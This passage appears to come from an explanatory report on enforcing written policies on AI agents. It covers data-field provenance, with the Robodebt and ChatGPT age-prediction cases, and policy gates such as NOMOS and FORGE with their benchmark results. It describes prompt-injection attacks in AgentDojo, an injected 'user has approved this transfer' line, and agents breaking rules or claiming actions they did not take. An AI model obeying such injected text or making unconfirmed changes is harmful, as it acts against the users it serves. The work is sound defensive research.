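A programmer choosing a field may take the one that is easiest to get, such as the order date, which is always available, instead of the delivery date, which depends on a courier's confirmation. The programmer might also assume from the name `purchase_date` that the field matches the rule, when the database's designer used it for the day the shop charged the card. To prevent these mistakes, the shop can record which event sets each field and have the person responsible for the refund policy confirm that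 the programmer chose the right one.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used the wrong measure on a much larger scale in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services tried to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. By law, a person's entitlement in any fortnight depended on their actual income in that fortnight, but the department used tax office figures that usually covered a much longer period, often a whole year.

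The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person for evidence that they did not under-report.
5. If they don't provide it, demand repayment.

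Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the second half:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Receives benefits? | No | Yes |
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income the student reports | None required | $0 |
| Averaged income ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | $1,000 per fortnight |

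If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the department would calculate an overpayment of $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 over the 13 fortnights. The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

In this example, the $26,000 total is accurate, it comes from an official source, and the student could not have altered it. It would pass the first three tests and fail only the fourth, because an annual total does not show when someone earned the money. An expert who reported to the official inquiry, the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

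The department had used the same tax data for years without this result. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, staff used to review the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest gaps between the tax figure and the reported income. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. An annual figure is good enough for choosing files to investigate. Under Robodebt, the department treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove the debt.

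The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Many had never replied to the department's letters. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, and some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. When people didn't reply, the department should have treated their fortnightly income as unknown, but it used the average instead.

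Replying did not always help. The online system showed people their employer's name and their total earnings for a period, often the whole year, and asked them to confirm the details. Some confirmed a correct total without any warning that the department would divide it evenly across fortnights and use the result against them. The total was reliable evidence of their income for the whole period, but not for each fortnight.

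In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. An auditor who checks only the calculation can miss that a system is applying its formula to the wrong field.

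In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not establish that a debt existed. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Some fields hold a judgement rather than a record of an event, such as a purchase date, and the value alone doesn't show this. ChatGPT's age category, for example, comes from a prediction system. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system looks at signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement lists the user's stated age as another signal, but the prediction can override it. The account settings show the result as either under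 18 or 18 and older.

Accounts in the younger category get ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. It also limits some content, such as graphic violence.

The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the system had classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate it would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the current rate may differ.

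The 12% figure doesn't reveal how often the system makes the opposite mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom it placed in the teen version. Even a low error rate for adults can affect many people, because most users are adults. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18, and suppose the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

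| | Classed as under 18 | Classed as adult |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 88 | 12 |
| 900 adults | 45 | 855 |

Of the 133 accounts in the teen version, 45 (about a third) would belong to adults. A program that received only the value "under 18" could not distinguish these adults from the minors, or a confident prediction from a borderline one.

Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what the field controls. A minor whom the system classes as an adult misses the protections of the teen version. If OpenAI had launched its planned "adult mode", the same error would also have given the minor access to erotic content. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes warnings inside the company about this risk. OpenAI has postponed the feature indefinitely. A company that reuses a field for a new rule should check the field's error rate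 again, even if it has worked well for the old rule.

Adults mistakenly classified as teens can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting the account's age. The verified credential replaces OpenAI's prediction, although a selfie alone may still produce only an estimate.

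The remedy has limits. In January OpenAI promised that users in the wrong category would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Its later help page says that verification is not available for every account, though adults can use it at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version. TechRadar reports that some adults object to giving more personal information to correct a mistake they did not make.

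### Verified access to cybersecurity help

Verification can also replace a model's guess about a user's intentions. Someone who asks for help finding a weakness in a program may want to fix the weakness or exploit it, and the request can be identical in both cases. If the user adds "I'm a security researcher", the model still has to guess whether that's true, because an attacker could just as easily say the same thing.

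In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each started a programme that lets security professionals apply for verified status. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for their teams. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for professionals who do work such as vulnerability research and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Both companies check users in advance, so the model no longer has to rely only on what users claim in the conversation.

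The verified status shows that the company has checked a person or an organisation, but not that the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. A genuine professional could attack a former employer, and a thief could use a professional's account. A rule about permission would need its own field, with the name of the owner who agreed, the systems the test covers and the date the permission ends.

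### Recording where a value came from

Hu and colleagues recommend storing information about each value alongside the value itself. One of their examples is a record about a person named Joe Smith, with a note that the information is self-reported, the date of the last update and the website it came from. Such a record might be good enough for a request for public information but not for access to a sensitive system. The shop could do the same for its refund fields:

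| Field | Value | Source | Last checked | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `purchase_date` | 26 October 2026 | Order database | 5 December | Never |
| `delivery_date` | Unknown | No confirmation from the courier | 5 December | Check again tomorrow |
| `cleared` | Yes | Staff review | 20 November | 20 December |
| `return_reason` | Too small | Customer | 5 December | End of this request |

A rule can then depend on a field's source as well as its value. The shop might accept the customer's word about why a $20 shirt doesn't suit them but ask staff to inspect a $900 coat.

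The value "unknown" is useful because an empty field can have several meanings. An empty `delivery_date` might mean the parcel is still in transit, the courier forgot to confirm delivery, or the order was for a download. Policy engines also treat missing fields in ways that can surprise a rule's author, as the previous section explained. With an explicit "unknown", the shop can write a rule for that case, such as asking the courier before refusing the refund.

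An expiry date turns an old value back into "unknown". In the table, the customer's clearance lasts a month, and then staff have to review the account again. Expiry suits fields that give someone a permission, but it can be dangerous for fields that protect someone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency remove any feature that let markers for vulnerable people expire automatically. Staff should contact the person first and remove the marker only with confirmation that the vulnerability has ended.

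### Approvals that work only once

A manager's approval is also a field, and an agent could use it for something the manager did not intend. If a manager approves a $60 refund on order 1047 and the system stores only `approved = true`, the agent might use the same approval for a second refund or a larger one. The approval should include the order number, the amount and an expiry time, and the gate should accept it only once.

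Someone could still copy a genuine approval and send it again, which security engineers call a replay attack. Hu and colleagues describe a standard defence, in which the system that needs the information supplies something for the other side to include in its signed reply. For the shop, this could work as follows:

1. The gate creates a random number for the refund request and sends it to the approval system.
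2. The manager approves the refund, and the approval system signs the order number, the amount and the random number together.
3. The gate checks the signature and confirms that all three values match the request.
4. The gate marks the random number as used and runs the refund.

A copy of an old approval would contain the wrong number for a new request. The gate has to check the number and mark it as used in a single operation, so that two simultaneous calls can't both pass.

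### Correcting a wrong value

The person a field describes is often the first to notice that it is wrong, but they need to know which value the system used. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see that the department had averaged their income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people subject to automated government decisions have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended making the rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

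The shop's agent could give the customer the date along with the refusal: "Our records show that you bought this on 26 October, which is more than 30 days ago." A customer who has a receipt with a later date can then send it in. The agent shouldn't change the recorded date based on the receipt alone, but it can pass the receipt to someone who can compare it with the payment records.

A successful appeal should also lead the company to look for other people with the same problem. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled a number of Robodebt debts because averaged income alone could not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. If a customer proves that a purchase date is wrong because of the November software import, the shop should check every order that the import changed.

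## Translating a written policy into conditions on fields

Even with a correct purchase date, the gate will make the wrong decision if its condition doesn't match the shop's policy. A programmer can translate one refund rule by hand, but an airline's policy may contain dozens of rules, so some developers now have a language model write the first draft. The model can misread a rule when drafting, just as it can in a conversation, but people and programs can look for the mistake in the draft before it affects a customer.

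### The British Nationality Act as a program

People translated written rules into logic long before language models could help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, wrote a large part of the 1981 Act in Prolog, a programming language in which a rule consists of a conclusion and its conditions. The Act's first provision, in simplified form, makes a person a British citizen if:

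- the person was born in the United Kingdom;
- the Act was in force on the date of birth; and
- on that date, a parent was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

To decide whether someone was a citizen, the program started from the conclusion, looked for rules that could establish it, and asked the user for any missing facts. It could also list the rules behind its answer. The project showed that a program could apply much of a real statute, even where one section used definitions from another.

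The programmers still had to interpret the text. Under the original Act, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, but that definition came in section 50, so a program based on the first section alone would have given the wrong answer for some children.

Other provisions needed a person's judgement. Applicants for naturalisation had to be of "good character", which logic can't define. A program can ask the user to decide, or it can answer that the applicant meets the requirements if they are of good character.

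The Act also presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom qualifies for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats any statement it can't prove as false, so a program can treat the child as qualifying until someone enters contrary evidence. This default suits the provision, but in other rules a missing fact may only mean that nobody has asked yet.

### Drafting once and applying many times

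Today a language model can draft the rules once, and a program can then apply them to every request. Anyone who knows the formal language can read the draft and see how the model interpreted the policy. If the model chose the subscriptions-only reading of the refund rule, the draft will contain a formula that allows refunds on orders of any age. The shop can also test the draft on the 40-day-old order. The program will give the same result, right or wrong, until someone changes the rules.

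This method also uses the model less. Yu and colleagues, who built the NOMOS gate, needed 40 model calls to translate an airline's policy, and the gate then took about three microseconds per decision. For comparison, they had a model read the whole conversation before every change to a booking. It made 347 checks in 250 simulated conversations, and those conversations took 74% longer on average than the ones with the gate. Agents completed similar numbers of tasks with either method.

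### How NOMOS translates a policy

NOMOS uses a language model for only one of its steps:

1. **Split the policy.** Ordinary code divides the text into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. **Extract rules.** For each clause, the model completes the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, and names the tools that the rule should guard.
3. **Check the rules.** Code compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't work.
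4. **Vote.** The model's output varies, so the system runs the extraction five times and keeps only rules that a majority of runs produced.
5. **Enforce.** The gate checks each tool call against the remaining rules. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent which rule and policy sentence apply.

For example, the model translated "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" using the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The gate blocks any call to that tool for a booking in basic economy.

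The fixed list prevents some mistakes. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy allowed. Now the model only chooses a blocking condition, and code determines whether the result is a prohibition or a requirement the agent must meet first.

Someone still has to write the list of predicates and the code to evaluate each one. The list for three customer-service domains contains 34. A programmer at the shop would have to define `purchase_over_30_days_old`, including whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery. The model could then match the refund rule to that predicate, but it couldn't add a new predicate for a clause the programmer had not anticipated.

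### Which facts the gate accepts

The NOMOS gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If an agent reads an invoice that contains the sentence "The user has approved this transfer" and repeats the claim, the gate still has no approval on record, because the user never gave one.

Like the shop's single-use approvals, a customer's confirmation covers only one attempt. In one simulated conversation, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking tool returned an error because of badly formatted data. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate blocked the call because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. Having to confirm again may annoy a customer who only wants the same booking, but the agent could have changed the details between attempts without the customer's agreement.

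The gate relies on structured records, which an attacker may be able to influence. One policy that Yu and colleagues tested lets a banking agent pay anyone who already appears in the account's transaction history. An attacker could send the account holder a small payment, appear in the history, and so become an approved recipient.

### Rules that can't work

The model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer, including duplicates from the five runs. The mechanical checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's candidates and 13% of the retailer's:

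| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool, and code can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| The condition needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The agent needs the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

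The last defect came from an instruction to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation, using either an email address or a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. A conversation under that rule would go like this:

1. The customer gives an email address.
2. The agent calls `find_user_id_by_email` to authenticate the customer.
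3. The gate blocks the call because the customer is not yet authenticated.
4. The agent tries the tool that searches by name and postcode, and the gate blocks that too.

If a rule blocked the search tools until the customer was authenticated, the customer could never proceed, because those tools are used for authentication. To find this error, the code uses a table of which tools can satisfy each condition. The table lists both search tools under authentication, so the code removes them from the rule and leaves the other tools blocked. The code checks each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

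A gate applies the instruction literally, whereas a human clerk would use common sense to correct it. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

A more capable model made similar mistakes. It wrote an authentication rule for the airline, whose system has no authentication tool, and applied it to all 14 tools. The gate would have refused every call, but a check removed the rule when the gate loaded it.

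### A rule that came out reversed

The mechanical checks can't detect a rule that works but means the wrong thing. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues also translated a telephone company's policy, which told agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The resulting rule blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue:

| Is the bill overdue? | Written policy | Translated rule |
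|---|---|---|
| Yes | The agent may send a payment request | Block |
| No | The agent should not send one | Allow |

The predicate and the tool both existed, and the bill could change from overdue to paid, so the rule passed every mechanical check.

The researchers found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. For every tool call, they calculated what the gate would have decided. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. NOMOS flags a rule for a particular tool if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls to that tool in these conversations, so it flagged this one.

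The model had also applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. The replay showed that the condition was useful there, where it refused none of 44 calls. The researchers could therefore remove it from payment requests and keep it for suspended lines.

A shop could do the same with past refunds, including those its staff handled. If a new rule would have refused nearly all of them, the shop should review the rule before using it. But the test needs enough records, and a completed task can contain a call that broke the policy. Replay also can't show how a conversation would have continued after a refusal.

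It missed a less extreme error in the airline's rules. The policy says that basic economy flights can't be modified, but another clause lets passengers change the cabin if they keep the same flights. The airline uses one tool for both kinds of change, and the rule blocked that tool for every basic economy booking. The researchers later found at least four cabin changes that were refused even though the policy allowed them. NormBench tests for missing exceptions like this one.

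### Results in customer service

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They used a separate set of handwritten rules to count violations, because the gate's own rules would not have revealed any clause that the translation had missed. The table counts only calls that changed something, such as a booking or an order, and leaves out calls that the gate blocked:

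| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed something | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Violation rate if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The violation rates depend on how the confirmation rule is read. Both policies require the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything, but they don't make clear whether one "yes" from the customer can cover a list of several changes. In the main figures, every change after the first counts as a violation. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the airline agent's original violation rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. The gate makes a large difference under either reading.

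With the gate, the airline agent made only about a third as many changes. A gate that blocked everything would prevent all violations, so the number of completed tasks matters too, and it did not fall significantly in either domain. The airline agent also became more consistent, with its estimated chance of completing the same task three times out of three rising from 23% to 37%.

The handwritten rules cover only 16 clauses of the airline's policy and 11 of the retailer's, so a low violation rate doesn't mean the agent followed the whole policy. The airline rules also wrongly forbid cabin changes in basic economy. That error accounts for 10 of the 234 airline violations without the gate, too few to change the overall result.

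More than half of the 40 remaining retail violations came from two clauses missing from the translation. One restricts where the agent may send a refund. No rule in the gate checked the destination, so the gate allowed refunds to the wrong card. A missing prohibition is easy to overlook because it never blocks anything or produces an error.

The agent in these tests was a small open model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules without a gate and so gain less from one. Llama 3.3, an older model with 70 billion parameters, broke rules even more often than Gemma. On the airline tasks, its violation rate fell from 86.9% without the gate to 7.1% with it, but with the gate it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

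### Legitimate work that the gate blocks

The drawback was much greater in some tests from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each type of work and translated each policy with NOMOS. Many of the resulting rules allowed the agent to act only on people, accounts or web addresses the user had named.

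| Type of work | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In workplace chat, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent then has to open a link that the user didn't name. An attacker would also want it to do this, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases. Banking customers more often name the person they want to pay, or choose someone they have paid before, so the same kind of rule blocks less of their work.

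The banking result also has an exception. In 8 of 288 attacked tasks, the attacker's instructions led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the attacker didn't get the money, but the account holder had not asked for the payments.

A company that adopts a gate therefore has to count the legitimate requests it refuses as well as the violations it prevents. Some refusals can come from the translation rather than the policy. In workplace chat, the model attached a condition about the recipient to several tools that have no recipient field, so the rule never blocked those calls. A mechanical check replaced the condition with a broader one, which made the rule stricter than the written policy. This repair alone reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed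 from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Linking each rule to its source

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, call their Datalog system FORGE; it first circulated as PCAS. A language model translates the policy and labels every formal rule with the clauses it came from. The labels make two checks possible:

- **Coverage:** does every clause in the policy have at least one formal rule?
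- **Entailment:** do the clauses cited for each rule actually support it?

The coverage check should reveal a gap if the translation of the shop's policy left out abusive customers. If the translation applied the 30-day limit to exchanges as well as refunds, the entailment check should show that no clause supports this. When a check fails because the original clause is ambiguous, the researchers recommend revising the policy before translating it again.

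FORGE can also work backwards from an action and list every combination of facts that would permit it. A manager who saw "the item is an order" listed alone as grounds for a refund would know that the time limit was missing. The researchers prove that the gate makes the decisions its rules require if it receives the right facts. The proof doesn't cover the translation, and they don't report how many errors their checks found.

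FORGE was tested on six τ²-bench tasks chosen to represent different kinds of violation. Three leading models from late 2025 attempted each task five times. With the policy in the prompt and no gate, the models passed 52 of 90 trials. With FORGE, they passed 88, even though their prompts no longer contained the policy and they had to learn about its rules from the gate's refusals.

A larger test on all 164 airline and retail tasks found smaller gains, because most tasks never led the agent to attempt a forbidden action. This time the agents kept the written policy in their prompts. The researchers divided the combinations of task and model according to whether FORGE had blocked anything in four trials:

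| | Airline, no gate | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no gate | Retail, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE blocked at least one action | 38.6% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| FORGE blocked nothing | 84.8% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| All combinations | 75% | 81% | 86% | 87% |

(The figures are average success rates. The last row combines the other two according to the number of task and model pairs in each.)

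A company can estimate the average benefit better from the bottom row than from the six selected tasks. That average still includes a substantial gain on the airline tasks where the rules mattered.

FORGE's airline rules also handle the exception that NOMOS missed. They block changes to the flights or dates of a basic economy booking but allow a cabin upgrade. A blocking condition can make this distinction if it checks both the ticket type and what the call would change.

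### A second model as critic

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate policies into Cedar, the language of the earlier refund example. Their system first builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. A language model then drafts the rules, and two critics check them. The "hard" critic uses Cedar's own software to find syntax errors, fields that aren't in the schema, contradictions, and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic, another language model, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text. The first model revises its draft in response to both.

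Mondl and colleagues tested the system on a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written code for 23 of those rules by hand. The new translation covered more of the policy, but Mondl and colleagues also had a model copy some restrictions from the existing code because the policy's text didn't contain them.

They then replayed recorded runs of agents on ordinary medical tasks. The agent had tried to change a record in 259 of these runs, and the Cedar rules blocked something in 253 of them. The researchers see this as evidence of broad coverage, but a rule set that blocked every change would have blocked something in all 259. They did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under the rules, so the result doesn't show whether the translation was accurate or just strict.

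The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with and to get confirmation before it changed a record. The original benchmark had no safety policy, so its tasks were not designed around these steps. An agent that received the refusals might have asked for confirmation and continued, but replay can't test that.

### Translating the rules back into English

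A critic that reads Cedar has to understand both the formal rule and the original sentence. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, make the comparison easier by translating each formal rule back into English. Their method has these steps:

1. A language model fills in a form for each policy sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, and under what condition.
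2. Ordinary code turns the form into formal rules.
3. The system writes each rule as an English sentence.
4. A separate model call decides whether the original sentence says the same thing.
5. A person reviews any rule that the model call, or one of five simpler checks, has flagged.

Suppose a hospital's policy lets an employee see a patient's medical identifier, but the formal rule grants access to the patient's whole record. A program that checks only the rule's structure would accept it, because the record exists and the employee's role is valid. In an earlier system by the same group, structural tests caught only 9.2% of planted errors. Translating the rule back into prose makes the error obvious, because the translation lets the employee read the patient's record, while the original policy mentions only the identifier.

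Habib and colleagues tried the new method on 714 sentences from four public datasets. They compared each result with the original sentence, without knowing which system had produced it, and judged 95.7% faithful. The remaining 31 contained errors. The checks flagged 10.5% of all sentences, or about 75, for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. A reviewer would therefore reread about three sentences for every error found, and the other five errors would not be reviewed.

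Translating each sentence faithfully does not guarantee that the final system enforces every condition. The form can record that students may register only until registration closes, but the access-control program that the researchers used can't evaluate such a condition. They kept it as a comment, which has no effect on decisions. They also tested a stricter version that left out conditional permissions, so students could not register at any time.

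For the refund rule, back-translation would help most if a staff member read the result. A model that adopted the subscriptions-only reading would write "The agent may refund orders of any age". A second model might accept this, because the original wording allows it. A staff member who knew that the shop wanted a time limit on orders would see the mistake.

The shop could use several of these checks together, since they find different errors:

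| Translation error | Example | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks its own remedy | The agent must look up the order before using any tool, including the lookup tool | Mechanical checks |
| The condition is reversed | The gate refuses refunds on purchases less than 30 days old | Replay of past refunds |
| A condition is missing | No rule mentions abusive customers | Coverage check |
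| The rule goes beyond the text | The 30-day limit also applies to exchanges | Entailment check or back-translation |
| The model chose the wrong reading of an ambiguous phrase | Orders of any age qualify | Review by someone who knows what the shop intended |

### Rules that require an action

A gate can block a forbidden call, but some rules require the agent to do something extra. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) presents a system for an in-car assistant that has to follow such rules. For example, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%".

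A language model translates this into a rule with five parts: the tool that reads the window positions, the fields to check, the comparison "greater than", the threshold of 20, and the call that closes a window. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the two rear windows are 0% and 10% open. If the assistant drafts a call to turn on the air conditioning, the system responds like this:

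1. It works out where the windows would be after the assistant's planned actions.
2. It finds that the driver's and front passenger's windows would be more than 20% open.
3. It sends the draft back with the two missing calls, ready to copy.
4. The assistant adds the calls, and the system checks the new draft.

The first step catches problems the assistant is about to cause. If the draft also opened every window to 50%, the system would detect that all four now had to close.

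This translation resolves an ambiguity that the researchers don't discuss. Their rule closes each window that is more than 20% open, so the rear window at 10% stays as it is. The original sentence could also mean that the assistant should close all the windows if any of them is more than 20% open. The system checks for unnecessary actions as well as missing ones, so it would flag an assistant that followed the second reading and closed the rear window. It translates the policy at the start of the first conversation that uses it, so the car manufacturer has no time to review this choice.

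Besides these rules, the system has 25 fixed checks, such as whether the assistant has invented an identifier or claimed to have done something it hasn't. In a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, it completed 24 tasks at least once, compared with 20 for the organisers' basic agent. It completed only 16 on all three attempts, compared with 15 for the basic agent. The checks behaved consistently, but the model wrote a different draft each time, and the checks didn't cover some of its mistakes.

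The system did worst on ambiguous requests. Code can check whether the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it needed to ask. The checks also increased token use from 82,000 to about 362,000 per attempt, and the time per turn from 3 seconds to 19, which is a long time for a driver to wait.

### When the written policy is wrong

All these methods check the translation against the written policy, but a policy can misstate what the organisation wants. Suppose the shop's staff have always refunded faulty goods even after 30 days, but whoever wrote the refund rule left this out. Under a perfect translation, a customer whose kettle failed after six weeks would get no refund. Coverage, entailment and back-translation checks would not reveal the mistake, because the formal rule matches the text.

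*PolicyBank* (2026) addresses this kind of gap. Its agent keeps notes on what the policy requires for each tool and revises them when it receives corrections during testing. If a tester said the shop should have refunded the kettle, the agent could record an exception for faulty goods instead of continuing to follow the incomplete policy.

The correction has to come from someone who knows what the shop wants, and one case may not show how far the exception extends. The agent might conclude that faulty goods have no time limit when the shop meant to allow a year. If the exception exists only in the agent's notes, staff and customers will also still be reading a different rule. The shop would do better to decide the new limit, rewrite the policy, and translate the rule again. It could then run old refund requests for faulty goods through the gate and check that the results match what its staff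 would have decided.

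## Which conditions code can check and which need judgement

Translating a policy into code only helps with rules that a program can evaluate. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) went through three policies for AI agents sentence by sentence and concluded that code could check about three-quarters of the requirements. Code could check some of the others too, but only if they were changed into different rules, for example if the shop replaced "abusive" with a list of forbidden words. Legal theorists have studied what a rule-maker gains and loses by such a change, and the companies that train AI models often prefer judgement for their own reasons.

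### Tests that state no rule

Hong and colleagues began with 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents. They looked for verifiable requirements, meaning that someone with the rule and a record of the agent's actions could establish whether the agent had complied. Most benchmarks had none:

| What the benchmark gives the agent | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No safety or security requirement | 49 | The agent should refuse to help forge a passport, but nothing instructs it to |
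| A general goal with undefined terms | 19 | "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" |
| Verifiable rules for all its tasks | 5 | An airline agent can't help if the customer has flown part of the trip |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 2 | Ask permission before clicking a particular button |
| Unclear | 5 | |

The first two rows make up 85% of the total. Unstated requirements can also contradict each other. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, a user asks whether a potential customer is qualified, "considering recent discussions", and the agent should refuse on privacy grounds. In another, the user asks the same thing "after assessing recent discussions", and the agent should answer. Hong and colleagues could not find a rule that fitted both.

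A shop can't use most of these benchmarks to learn how well an agent follows a written policy. A benchmark without rules can still be useful, though. If researchers want to know whether a model's training makes it refuse to forge a passport, an instruction to refuse would spoil the test. The 85% figure describes what researchers measure, and companies may write their policies more carefully.

All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules were for domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks. A company can list what an agent must not do with each of a dozen booking tools, but it would struggle to do the same for an agent that can open any website and run any command.

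### Three policies, sentence by sentence

Hong and colleagues then examined the airline policy from τ²-Bench and the policy from CAR-bench, a test for in-car voice assistants. They added a third policy for agents that handle medical records. The medical benchmark had no policy of its own, so they used language models to generate 88 rules, partly by listing ways the agent could cause harm. (These are the 88 rules that Mondl and colleagues translated into Cedar.)

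After removing sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not act on, they had 126 requirements:

| Policy | Requirements | Code can check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

About two-thirds of the 93 need only a check on the tool call before it runs, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on the ticket. Most of the others need a fixed output format, a confirmation request from the system instead of the model, or a message written in advance. Only five, all medical, need more complicated methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

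Some of the requirements counted as checkable by code would need an expert's help to write the check. The researchers wrote checks for only 23 of the 34 medical requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as which units are suitable for which drug. The count also gives every requirement the same weight, so a rule against cancelling a stranger's flight counts no more than a trivial one. The 74% figure is a rough guide to what another company would find, because it comes from only three policies, one of them written by models.

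### What the checks changed

To measure the effect of the checks, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without them. The agents had the full written policy in their prompts both times. In the runs without blocking, the checks only recorded violations:

| Test | Model | Runs that broke a checkable rule, no blocking | Tasks completed, no blocking | Tasks completed, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
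| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, one tool per type of request | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, general web requests | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
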